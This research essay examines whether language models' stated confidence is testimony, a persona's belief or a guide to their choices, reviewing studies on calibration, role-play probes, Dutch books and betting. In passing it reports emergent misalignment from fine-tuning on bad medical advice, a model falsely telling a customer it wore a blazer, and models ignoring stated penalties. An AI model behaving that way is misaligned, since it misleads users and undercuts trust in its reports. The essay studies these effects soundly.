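*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 ICML paper on models that take images as well as text, rejects the comparison with measurement. It argues that calibration is a suitable test for signals like token probabilities, but that a statement such as "I'm 95% sure" is testimony, and judging it by calibration is a category error. A witness who says she is 95% sure that she saw a certain man should be able to give reasons, and her confidence should depend on them. She should also become less sure if she learns of something that undermines those reasons (a defeater), such as a broken street lamp.

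On this view, the number is about who directed the film. Someone who is 95% sure it was Fincher might explain that she remembers his name from the credits, which is a reason to think he directed it. If her 95% were about how often she would repeat the answer, the credits would be irrelevant, and she would need to talk about her own habits.

The paper includes a small experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 image-classification items. The tests added noise to the images, covered parts of them, challenged the model's answer in text, or pressured it without giving a reason. The model cited specific visual details, but when the images were mildly degraded, its stated confidence stayed near the maximum even as the evidence it described weakened.

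High confidence about what a slightly damaged image shows can be justified. Most people can recognise a dog in a grainy photograph and should stay nearly certain that they are seeing one. Confidence should fall only as much as the chance of being right falls, and 30 items are too few to measure that chance well.

More generally, a claim can be testimony and still be open to a calibration test. The weather forecaster's 70% is testimony, since she can explain it from the charts and should change it if new charts arrive. We can still check whether it rains on 70% of the days when she says 70%. Calibration can even help detect the fault in the experiment if testers calculate it separately for damaged images. Separating the days with falling pressure exposed the forecaster who always said 50% in the same way. The term "category error" therefore seems too strong.

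Calibration doesn't test whether the reasons a model gives are related to its stated confidence. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) suggests that often they aren't. It varied parts of the written analysis that came before a vision-language model's confidence scores and measured how much the distribution of possible scores changed. For the model's confidence in what it saw, the change was very small in about 64 to 73% of cases. After training intended to improve calibration, the share of such cases rose to about 70 to 79%. Some of the varied analyses may have warranted the same confidence, but the training evidently didn't make the confidence depend more on the analysis.

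Language models are at least somewhat sensitive to evidence, though. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that they gave high confidence when they had evidence that fitted the question and low confidence when the evidence was irrelevant.

A deeper objection is that a witness has to mean what she says. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, which language models can't plausibly have. If so, a model's "95%" is neither testimony nor an expression of credence, though it could still be informative. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats chatbots' apparent speech as a kind of make-believe, and connects the study of chatbots with the way people learn from scientific instruments. A user could then play along with the conversation while treating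 the 95% as an instrument reading, and test it by checking the model's readings against the facts.

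## A model playing Darwin: whose confidence is reported

An actor playing a doctor can say "I'm 90% sure it's measles" without having any opinion about the rash, because the confidence belongs to the character. If a language model produces its replies in a similar way, its stated confidence could also belong to a character, who could be 90% sure of something even if the model itself has no beliefs.

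### Characters with beliefs

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, defend this view for base models. Given the opening of a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, a base model generates what such an assistant would plausibly say next. Suppose its training ended before Argentina won the men's football World Cup in 2022, and it generates the claim that France are the champions. Shanahan and colleagues argue that the model is playing a truthful character who believes this, because a knowledgeable person in 2018 would have. They deny that the model itself literally believes it.

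On this view, honest mistakes still differ from invention. If a user regenerates the reply many times, a character who is sincerely wrong about France will keep naming France, while one who is making things up will give varied answers. Agreement between samples would then be a sign of what the character believes, whether or not the belief is true.

Shanahan and colleagues add that the model doesn't settle on one character in advance. They compare it to a chatbot playing twenty questions, which doesn't choose an object at the start but gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user regenerates the final reveal, the object may change. Similarly, several characters can fit a conversation so far. Suppose half of them, weighted by probability, would say they are 95% sure that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and the other half would say 55%. Averaging removes noise from one speaker's reports,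 but here it would mix reports from different characters, and the average of 100 reports would be about 75%, which none of the characters would say.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea to current chat models. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters as it learns to predict text, and that later training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs to the model but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with characters in a novel.

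They also consider how to interpret a character's mistakes. If someone in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may want the character to be wrong, not know the right figure, or be using the number for something else, such as a coded message. A wrong answer followed by "95%" can be read similarly. The model may be portraying an overconfident assistant, or it may be unable to estimate how likely the answer is to be right. Both get the same bad score on a calibration test, although a different prompt might fix the first problem and probably not the second.

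### Imitating a calibrated speaker

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), which argues for a different kind of model, objects that language models learn how people express confidence, not how often people are right when they express it. Meyer and colleagues similarly warn that stated confidence may be "learned rhetoric". The worry would remain even if the numbers were accurate, because the model might be imitating a calibrated person, as Lin and colleagues warn.

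Suppose a quiz champion gets 90% of questions about capitals right and 60% of questions about medieval dates, and gives those percentages when asked. A model that copies her numbers by subject will be calibrated if its accuracy matches hers in both subjects. If it gets 95% of the medieval dates right, its copied 60% will be 35 points too low. So one way to detect imitation is to test subjects where the model's knowledge differs from that of the people it learned from. Another is to teach the model new facts and see whether its confidence rises only on questions about those facts. Kadavath and colleagues ran the first kind of test by comparing two models trained on different text, but they measured P(IK), not written percentages, and the differences they found were small.

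A copied number also needn't be related to what the model does next. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined when four models declined to answer. For all four, stated confidence improved predictions of when they declined, even when those predictions already used a separate, better-calibrated measure of confidence. The improvement was modest (0.035 to 0.064 in R²). This result is evidence against a shallow imitation that picks up only the usual tone for a topic, but not against a thorough one, since someone imitating a careful person would also decline when unsure.

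However, the more thoroughly a model imitates a speaker's confidence, the less the imitation differs from a report of the model's own confidence. Marks and colleagues point out that a model can't reliably continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 unless it can multiply. Likewise, the best way to predict what a well-calibrated speaker would say about a particular answer is to estimate whether that answer is right, so a model that perfectly imitated an honest forecaster would have to make a forecast itself.

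*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) offers some support for the idea that models have an estimate to express. It trained Llama 3 8B to state better-calibrated confidence and examined what changed inside the model. Training mainly changed how the late layers turned internal states into a confidence level, which moved many wrong answers from high to low confidence without lowering confidence everywhere. We would expect this if the model already had the information but had been expressing it badly.

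### Fifteen people from the past

On most questions, a truthful assistant's opinions match what the model has learned, so nobody can tell which of the two a stated confidence refers to. The two differ when the model plays someone with outdated views. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used 15 personas, ten of them historical figures and five general types from past eras. For each persona, they had 120 false statements that the person would probably have accepted and another 120 on similar topics that the person would have rejected. One of the statements Darwin would probably have accepted was that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light waves.

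To measure what the model represents as true, the researchers trained a probe on its activations for 800 true and 800 false statements. They then rescaled the probe's scores so that the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1. A score of 0.43 means that a statement's activations lie a little less than halfway from a typical falsehood to a typical truth, not that the model is 43% confident in the statement.

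When prompted to be one of these people, Llama 3.3 70B stayed in character on every question about its identity, but its truth scores hardly changed. Sturgeon and colleagues also tried three kinds of training. The first used 300 replies in character. The second used a written description of the character's outlook, then the model's own self-descriptions as the character. The third used bad medical advice, which is known to make models malicious on unrelated subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment.

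They also tested how firmly the model held to false claims. They presented a claim as the model's own statement, told it that many experts disagreed, and counted how often it stood by the claim. Separately, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in truth score | Stood by the false claim | Reasoned from it |
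|---|---|---|---|
| 300 replies in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that caused broad misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't fully comparable with the others because it doesn't involve historical characters. Its 0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, and its percentages cover a wider mix of false claims. The 0.124 is uncertain because the paper elsewhere uses the same figure for a gap between falsehoods a character would accept and those the character would reject.

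The first row is the most informative about ordinary role-play. The model sounded like the character but usually abandoned the character's false beliefs when challenged, often while still speaking in the character's voice. It stood by 65% of the true statements that the character would also have accepted, so it wasn't simply giving way to pressure.

Suppose this model, speaking as Darwin, said it was 95% sure that the aether exists. The 95% would fit Darwin's opinion but conflict with the model's truth score. The answer would count as extremely overconfident if graded by modern science, but not if graded by the science of 1882. Sturgeon and colleagues didn't ask for percentages, though, so we don't know that the model would say 95%. Its own doubt might affect the number even while it continued to speak as Darwin.

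The probe may also measure something other than belief, such as how plausible or coherent a statement is. Its scores predicted only weakly which claims the model would defend. The share defended rose from about 7% for statements one standard deviation below the average score to 27% for those one standard deviation above it.

The main analysis put the statements in the user's part of the conversation, so the probe could have missed Darwin's opinions if a persona is active only while the model writes its own replies. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports signs of this from a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B. Sturgeon and colleagues checked for this problem by putting the statements in the model's own replies, and their results didn't change significantly.

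Other conversations have produced much larger changes. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B a scripted conversation in which the model talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. By the end, the direction in its activations that had separated true answers from false ones had reversed for questions about chakras. It stayed roughly the same for general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the direction flipped back and forth with the speaker. The change was much smaller when the model had only written a story on a similar theme.

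Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversals as role-play rather than changes in what the model believes. Their results needn't contradict those of Sturgeon and colleagues, because Lampinen's questions were about the subject of the conversation, while half of Sturgeon's historical statements were about general knowledge of the era. But the results make the model's own view harder to identify. If an internal truth signal can change with the character the model is playing, then finding a signal that matches a stated "95%" wouldn't show that the confidence was the model's rather than the character's.

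### Experts, laypeople and their numbers

Few studies have measured how a persona affects the stated number itself. Xiong and colleagues compared prompts that called for a confident or a cautious model and found little difference. Zhou and colleagues' cautious prompt had a large effect, but the model may just have been following the prompt's instruction to give low numbers.

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found a clearer effect of character. They had Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o play an expert, a layperson or a randomly chosen person. The model read ten multiple-choice science questions and estimated how many it could answer correctly. It answered them in response to a separate prompt. All three models gave higher estimates as experts and lower ones as laypeople, although their accuracy was similar in every role. Llama and Claude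 also underestimated themselves more when playing women than when playing men, while GPT-4o's estimates varied little with gender. (The paper contradicts itself about the effect of playing an Asian person.)

These estimates are clearly faulty as reports of the model's own chance of success, because they change when that chance doesn't. They make more sense as descriptions of the character. If a model playing a layperson expects to get four out of ten hard physics questions right, that may be a good estimate for a layperson. If the model then gets eight right, the two numbers differ because it played the layperson when it estimated but not when it answered.

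This may not apply to confidence in a single answer. The models forecast a total before answering anything, like P(IK) or the students' estimates for 50 questions. In "Uruguay, 80%", the character has already given the answer, and even a layperson can be sure of some things. The three models are also from 2024, and GPT-4o's more even results suggest such effects can differ a lot between models.

The model's own habits also affect its characters. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models play the characters in 40 stories. At 3,846 decision points, they compared what each character did with what the model did without the persona. The persona changed the outcome in fewer than one case in five. When the two differed, the model without the persona was usually more cautious. The study didn't measure confidence, but if the same holds for percentages, a boastful pundit's "100%"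 could sometimes come out as 90%, which would match neither the pundit's confidence nor the model's.

### Model, conversation or persona

Philosophers who attribute beliefs to language models still have to decide which entity has them. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers avoids the dispute over whether they really have beliefs by speaking of quasi-beliefs, roughly the beliefs a system behaves as if it had. He argues that the entity with quasi-beliefs is tied to a single conversation.

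Beckmann and Butlin set out Chalmers's reasons. The model, as a fixed set of weights, doesn't change when a user tells it something, and it behaves so differently in different conversations that no single set of beliefs fits it. A particular computer doesn't work either, because one conversation can move between servers in New York, Texas and California, and each server handles many conversations at once. That leaves the instance, which is the model at work on one conversation. But a chat service may switch to another model halfway through, so Chalmers chooses what he calls a thread, the series of instances that handle the conversation one after another.

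According to Beckmann and Butlin, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman reach a similar conclusion from a different theory. They hold that something has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. In their view, a fairly simple set of beliefs and desires predicts what an instance will do, but no such set predicts what a whole model will do.

Beckmann and Butlin agree that the instance is a better candidate than the model, but they reject threads. Within a conversation, a model carries forward much more than the words. In one case they cite, Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, and its activations represented "rabbit", the final word, before it began the second line. A different model that took over halfway would reread the text and form its own internal states, perhaps with a different last word planned. Likewise, if one model wrote "Uruguay" and another took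 over to add "80%", the second would be rating an answer it hadn't produced.

They also propose two candidates based on personas. A persona, in their sense, is a stable character that can recur, not just any part the model can play. One example is Aura, Chalmers's name for a character who claims to be conscious and tends to emerge in long conversations about the model's experience. In another small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin started with a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had become Aura. They altered the stored activations from its earlier replies but left the text unchanged. The model then called itself a language model ten times out of ten, whereas without the change it had called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. This suggests that those activations carried at least part of the persona.

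A persona could be a separate subject in each conversation, or a single subject across all the conversations in which a given model adopts it. This choice determines whether percentages the model states as that persona in two different conversations come from the same subject.

| Candidate | Two separate chats with the assistant | One chat, before and after a change of persona | One chat, before and after a change of model |
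|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Same | Same | Different |
| Instance | Different | Same | Different |
| Thread | Different | Same | Same |
| Persona within an instance | Different | Different | Different |
| Persona across a model's chats | Same | Different | Different |

The case for the instance over the persona resembles what most people say about Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed greatly after an iron rod went through his brain. He was still Gage, and he kept his memories. An instance that becomes Aura likewise keeps access to everything that came before. The case for the persona is that its opinions and values are more coherent, and coherence is a large part of what makes it useful to attribute beliefs to anything. The main objection to a persona that spans many chats is that nothing connects those chats. Two of them can contain contradictory beliefs, and neither has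 access to the other.

Beckmann and Butlin use Sturgeon and colleagues' results to argue that historical figures such as Darwin are shallow roles on top of a deeper persona, such as the assistant, rather than personas in this sense. The assistant would then be pretending to have Darwin's 95% confidence, much as the actor pretends to have 90%, and there would be no second subject who was sure about the aether.

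The choice of subject also affects what a calibration test measures. Researchers usually ask each question in a fresh conversation. If the subject is the instance, a test with 1,000 questions collects one number from each of 1,000 subjects, none of which has a track record. This would be more like asking 1,000 graduates of the same school for one forecast each than following one forecaster for years. Users can still judge from the results how far to trust the next instance. It also seems odder on this view for stated confidence to refer to sample frequency, because an instance would then be claiming something about what other instances would say. If the subject is the model, or a persona that spans its chats, calibration and sample frequency are both facts about a single subject.

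### Is the assistant just another character?

Marks and colleagues give several reasons to think the default assistant is continuous with the other characters. Models represent it internally with many of the same features they use for people in stories. Assistants also sometimes describe themselves as human. Claude has written about "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blazer. Outside the chat format, a model may not respond as the assistant at all. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", it continued them as if they were part of a computer file.

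But some of the assistant's traits appear where it isn't speaking. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a probability problem and a request for help with mass poisoning. The message broke off just before the result. Claude continued it with "heads", which meant the probability problem, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. The base model usually gave the two results about equal probability in tests like this. The words belonged to the user, yet the assistant's preferences seem to have affected them. (The 88% is also hard to read as a credence, since Claude had no evidence about how the coin had landed.)

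*llms roleplay characters*, a forum essay, argues that most developers specified how they wanted the assistant to behave and left the base model to infer what kind of person would behave that way. The first chatbot of this kind had no earlier examples to draw on, whereas a model playing Darwin has his letters and books.

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the model has aims or beliefs apart from those of the character it plays. On one view, the model is like an alien actor with aims of its own, playing the assistant. The assistant's stated 80% could then differ from the model's own credence. On the opposite view, the model is like a neutral simulation in which the assistant lives, and the only credence is the assistant's. The stable truth scores of a model playing Darwin suggest that the model keeps information the character doesn't express. This is compatible with both views, because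 even a neutral simulator needs a store of facts to write any character well, and it can have those facts without having aims or opinions about them.

For stated confidence, the most important difference between the assistant and a prompted Darwin may be training. A method like RLCR penalises the assistant when its percentages don't match its results, while a prompted Darwin only has to sound like Darwin. The assistant could still be a character. If a novelist made her fictional doctor's diagnoses her own best guesses, readers could learn something about measles from the doctor.

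## Bets and decisions: whether one degree of belief explains a model's choices

Whether a stated confidence belongs to a model or to a character it plays, it should fit the choices that the model or character makes. The weather forecaster's "70%" was easy to take as a credence partly because she also cancelled her picnic. Ramsey and Savage measured belief from choices, and researchers can do something similar with language models. Models are easier to study than people in one respect, because a researcher can put the same case to a model in many separate conversations, so its answer to one question can't influence its answer to the next.

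### One number behind sixteen replies

Smolin and Wilder gave nine models three sets of 500 cases, and each case depended on an unknown fact. In the first set, the model read a patient's profile, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown was whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read about a social science experiment with two conditions, and the unknown was which condition gave the higher average result.

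Every case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the unknown fact was, as a number, on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as a choice among five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these simply asked, for example, whether to screen the patient. The remaining twelve formed four matched triplets, such as this one:

- Screen the patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 33.3%.
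- Accept or decline a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.
- Decide whether to screen the patient, given that missing a case costs twice as much as screening a healthy person.

If the probability of disease is $p$, the bet is worth $2p - (1-p)$ on average, which is positive when $p$ is above one third. In the last version, screening has an expected loss of $1-p$ and not screening has an expected loss of $2p$, so screening is also better when $p$ is above one third. The other triplets replace the 2 with 4, 9 or 19, which lowers the threshold to 20%, 10% or 5%. A model that assigns the disease a probability of 15% should therefore answer no to all three versions at the two higher thresholds and yes to all three at the two lower ones.

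Smolin and Wilder then asked whether one hidden number per case could account for all 16 replies. In their statistical model, each case has a number $z$ between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. The stated probability scatters around $z$, and the chance of a "yes" to decision $j$ is given by

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{yes}_j)}{1-\Pr(\text{yes}_j)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0.$$

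The constants $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are the same for every case. They set the value of $z$ at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and how sharply that likelihood changes around it. Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants from some of the cases. For new cases, they inferred $z$ from one group of replies and used it to predict the other replies.

This method worked well for the most capable models. It put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time and explained 60 to 90% of the variance, whether it was predicting decisions from stated probabilities or the reverse. Adding a second hidden number per case did not detectably improve the results. When the constants were tied to the instructed thresholds, the method could also predict choices in a format or subject it hadn't been fitted to. It did much worse on less capable models.

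For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive performance (measured above chance) that Smolin and Wilder got by inferring $z$ from every reply except the one they were predicting.

Weaker models showed framing effects, with thresholds that differed between versions of the same choice. They often needed a higher $z$ to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it wasn't worded as a bet. Risk aversion could explain some of this. The strongest of the three models that Smolin and Wilder plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the thresholds in the instructions.

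Because $z$ is on the same scale as the stated probability, the result means that a strong model starts to recommend screening at roughly the stated probability where it should, given the harm of a missed diagnosis. We would expect this if the stated probability is about the patient's disease, but there would be no obvious reason for it if the number were about how often the model would repeat its answer.

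However, the models were prompted to reason before they chose. A capable model might write down an estimate of 15%, compare it with the threshold and choose accordingly. Its choices would then fit its estimate because it worked from a written number each time. The model would still be using the number as a probability of disease, but the fit would be weaker evidence that it had a belief before it started writing.

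### Different reasoning, different beliefs

Smolin and Wilder also tested how much a belief depends on the particular conversation, which bears on the dispute over whether beliefs belong to the model or the instance. They used two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, and 30 cases from each subject. For each case, each model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning without being told to settle on a number. Smolin and Wilder then continued each piece five times with a request for a probability.

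About half of the variation in the probabilities the model stated for a case came from which piece of reasoning it had followed. In an invented example, the model might answer 25%, 30% and 25% when its reasoning focuses on a patient's age, and 10%, 15% and 10% when it focuses on his healthy weight. The choices showed a similar pattern. One reply usually predicted another better when both followed the same reasoning, though replies that followed different reasoning still predicted each other to some extent.

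Keeling and Street worried that chance determines which percentage a model states. But if half of the variation across repeated reports comes from reasoning that also affects the model's choices, some of it is better described as different instances reaching different conclusions than as noise in reporting one fixed credence. An average over 100 conversations would then be like a poll of instances, and it might not match the credence any one of them would act on.

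### Bets that can't lose

Smolin and Wilder tested whether a model treats one proposition consistently across many decisions. A person's credences should also fit together across propositions. A set of stated probabilities is coherent if some probability distribution could produce all of them. De Finetti proved that a finite set is coherent exactly when nobody can make a guaranteed profit by betting at the odds it implies. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used this theorem to measure coherence in *Dutch Books for Language Models*.

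Andrews and Sarkar showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked about the next day's return, measured in units of the stock's usual daily variation. They divided the possible returns into four ranges: below −1, between −1 and 0, between 0 and 1, and above 1. These ranges combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, and they asked about each event in a separate conversation. A computer program then found the bets with the largest guaranteed profit per unit of total stake.

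In one example, a model gave these probabilities:

| Event | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| Return between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 |
| Return between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 |
| Return between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 |

The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is only 0.7833. Suppose a bettor buys a third of a £1 ticket on each of the first two events and sells a third of a £1 ticket on the last. Whatever the stock does, the payouts cancel, and the bettor keeps a third of the difference between the last ticket's price and the combined price of the first two, or about 1.1p.

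The same figure can be interpreted more easily as the smallest amount that lets us make the probabilities coherent without changing any of them by more than that amount. Here, we can do this by raising the first two by about 0.011 and lowering the third by the same amount.

Average profits ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts were typically about 0.2 percentage points from coherence, and Mistral's about 20 points. A model that gave 70% both to an event and to its opposite would score 0.2. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but the models differed far less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216.

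These results needn't conflict with those of Smolin and Wilder. An error of 0.2 points would rarely change a decision about whether a probability is above 10% or 20%, while an error of 20 points often would. A strong model could therefore fail de Finetti's strict test and still have a degree of belief that predicts its choices well.

GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the prompt included an irrelevant remark, such as that the person asking had had coffee that morning. Incoherence rose most when the remark was that the person felt optimistic or that their "gut" said 70%. Since 95% of the model's answers were identical across five attempts, random sampling was not the main cause of the incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in one message, the incoherence almost disappeared.

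Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar difference with questions about future events, such as whether a film would score at least 95% on a review site. They tested whether three models broke three basic rules, such as the rule that an event can't be more likely than a broader event that includes it. When the questions were asked in separate conversations, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When they were asked in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

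One explanation is that each instance has coherent beliefs, but separate instances disagree. Another is that a model that can see its earlier numbers adjusts the new ones to add up. A researcher could help to distinguish these explanations by secretly changing an earlier number in the conversation. If the model fits its later answers to the changed number, at least part of the coherence comes from adjusting answers to match the numbers it can see.

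Andrews and Sarkar point out that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to its beliefs. Coherence also isn't a sign of good judgment, since a forecaster who was certain that every share price would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent.

### Is a model obliged to be coherent?

Being open to a Dutch book counts against a forecaster only if she ought to be coherent. Hofweber and colleagues call something irrational if it breaks the norms of rationality, as a person with contradictory beliefs does, and arational if those norms don't apply to it, as with a toaster.

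They argue that a model trained only to predict text is arational. People's beliefs should be coherent because they are about a world that contains no contradictions. The text such a model learns from is full of contradictions, so a model that reproduces them is doing what it was trained to do. In their view, the norms of coherence do apply to models trained further to be truthful. Their argument uses a theorem that the philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998. For any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that has a lower Brier score however the world turns out.

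In the stock example, the model could have closed the gap of 0.0334 by raising the first two probabilities and lowering the last, each by a third of the gap. Its total squared error on the three events would then have been about 0.0004 lower, whichever range the return fell in. The improvement is small, but a forecaster who cares about accuracy has no reason to turn it down.

The argument seems sound for a model that aims at truth, but it is hard to tell whether a given failure is irrational. Chat models are usually trained first to predict text, so an incoherent answer could be a failure to meet the standard of truth or a successful prediction of incoherent text. Hofweber and colleagues suggest training models on text whose contradictions researchers can control.

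Models can also be coherent without being obliged to be. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested models trained only to predict text and found that larger and more capable ones followed Bayes' theorem more closely when updating their probabilities on new evidence. A good predictor of sensible people's writing would often follow the rules those people follow, so this result is compatible with Hofweber and colleagues' view. But coherent numbers alone can't show that a model has beliefs in their sense.

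### When choices depart from the number

In other experiments, models' choices matched their stated confidence much less well. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or decline exam questions. They used Kalai and colleagues' scoring, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and none for declining, but their prompt stated the penalty for a mistake, up to 100 points, instead of the confidence threshold. A model should therefore answer only if its confidence is at least 91% when the penalty is 10 points, or 99% when it is 100.

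The models almost never declined, however large the penalty. The table shows results for four of them on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are scaled to account for penalty size.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Choices that fitted it | Actual score | Score if its stated confidence had decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
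| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |

All four models would have done much better by following a simple rule based on their own confidence numbers. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made hardly any difference.

Wang and colleagues concede that stated confidence might not be the belief that guides the choice. But a hidden belief would have to be above 99% to justify answering at the highest penalty, on a test where these models were mostly wrong. Perhaps something besides points affects the choice. The forecaster's bets were an imperfect guide to her beliefs because she might disapprove of gambling, and a chat model may similarly have a strong tendency to answer. With a confidence of 67% and a penalty of 10, answering loses 2.6 points on average, so a tendency equivalent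 to a 3-point bonus for answering would explain the choice. With a penalty of 100, however, answering loses about 32 points. If the tendency had a fixed strength, the models should stop answering at some point as the penalty grows, and they showed little sign of this. It seems more likely that they largely ignored the penalty.

The gap isn't universal. In Kumaran's answer-or-abstain experiments, for instance, confidence ratings did help to predict which answers models would stand by.

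*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compares models' stated confidence with their bets. The researchers first offered seven models bets in a market that priced a fair coin's chance of landing heads at 25% or 75%. Six of the seven always bet on the side that the price made favourable. The researchers then asked for the models' confidence about real questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and, separately, offered them bets at the market's odds. No model's bets matched its stated confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side given their stated confidence. But the bets weren't random, because each model tended to bet on the same side when told to maximise a different function of its winnings.

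The models saw the market's probability only when they bet, which could reasonably have changed their estimates. But a model whose estimate moved part of the way towards the market's should bet less, not switch sides. A simpler explanation is that some models bet on whichever outcome they gave the higher probability. Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance and the market's probability is 80%. The event is likely, but a bet on it is overpriced, so the model should bet against it. The warm-up wouldn't have exposed this mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely.

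Pal and colleagues also gave models trivia questions and a search tool to use when unsure. Models tended to search more when their confidence was lower, but for most the relationship was far from perfect, and for Mistral's stated confidence there was almost none. Good calibration poorly predicted consistency, with an average correlation of only 0.17 across all the experiments.

Both studies make assumptions about the model's goals. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, avoided this with a test that works for a wide range of goals. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease and then, in separate conversations, diagnoses the disease in 40 of them. If the 30% reflects everything the model can tell about these patients, the disease should be equally common among the 40 and the other 60. If 20 of the 40 have it but only 10 of the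 60, the diagnoses contain information that the stated probability left out.

Yamin and colleagues found that, in all 16 combinations of four medical tasks with four models or settings, the decisions contained some information about the disease that the stated probabilities did not. The amount was usually small for the stronger models. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by an average of 5 to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout. In most combinations, higher stated probabilities were associated with choices better suited to a patient who was ill.

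The branching experiment suggests that this kind of failure may arise because the report and the diagnosis came from separate conversations. The model may have picked out different details about the patient in each. The diagnosis would then contain information that the report lacks, even if each instance reported its own belief perfectly, and this can look like a model knowing more than it reports. Asking for both after the same piece of reasoning would help to show how much of the gap comes from using separate conversations.

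### Events in the world and the model's own answers

Results are best when recent models are asked about facts such as a patient's disease, and worst when models are asked to act on doubts about their own answers. Capability explains part of this difference, since older models such as GPT-4o did badly on Pal and colleagues' bets, which were also about events in the world. But some evidence suggests that the subject matters too.

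*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) asked models for the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win in football matches, and separately for their overall confidence in the forecast. The match probabilities, averaged over seven model versions, were fairly close to the observed frequencies. The overall confidence separated better forecasts from worse ones. The result the models rated most likely was correct 73.1% of the time in the most confident group, against 49.8% in the least confident. But the overall confidence wasn't a calibrated probability of being right, so it was harder to interpret than the match probabilities.

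Models seem especially poor at judging themselves relative to others. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), stated confidence was no better than chance at predicting when a model's forecast would beat an outside one, with AUROCs between 0.463 and 0.501. Asking directly for the probability of beating the outside forecast raised the AUROC only to 0.594. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compared each model's prediction of its own success with the average of 20 models' predictions about themselves. The average was nearly always the better predictor of that model's success. A model's confidence in its own success may therefore mostly reflect how hard a question is for models in general.

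Models' confidence also seems less coherent when it concerns their own answers. In the experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, models' confidence in four mutually exclusive options added up to far more than 100%. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, someone betting against all four would have made a guaranteed profit of 0.24 to 0.54 per unit of stake, more than they could have made against any of Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models. But the two studies used different models and questions, and the guaranteed profit would still have been at least 0.09 if the options had appeared as the user's.

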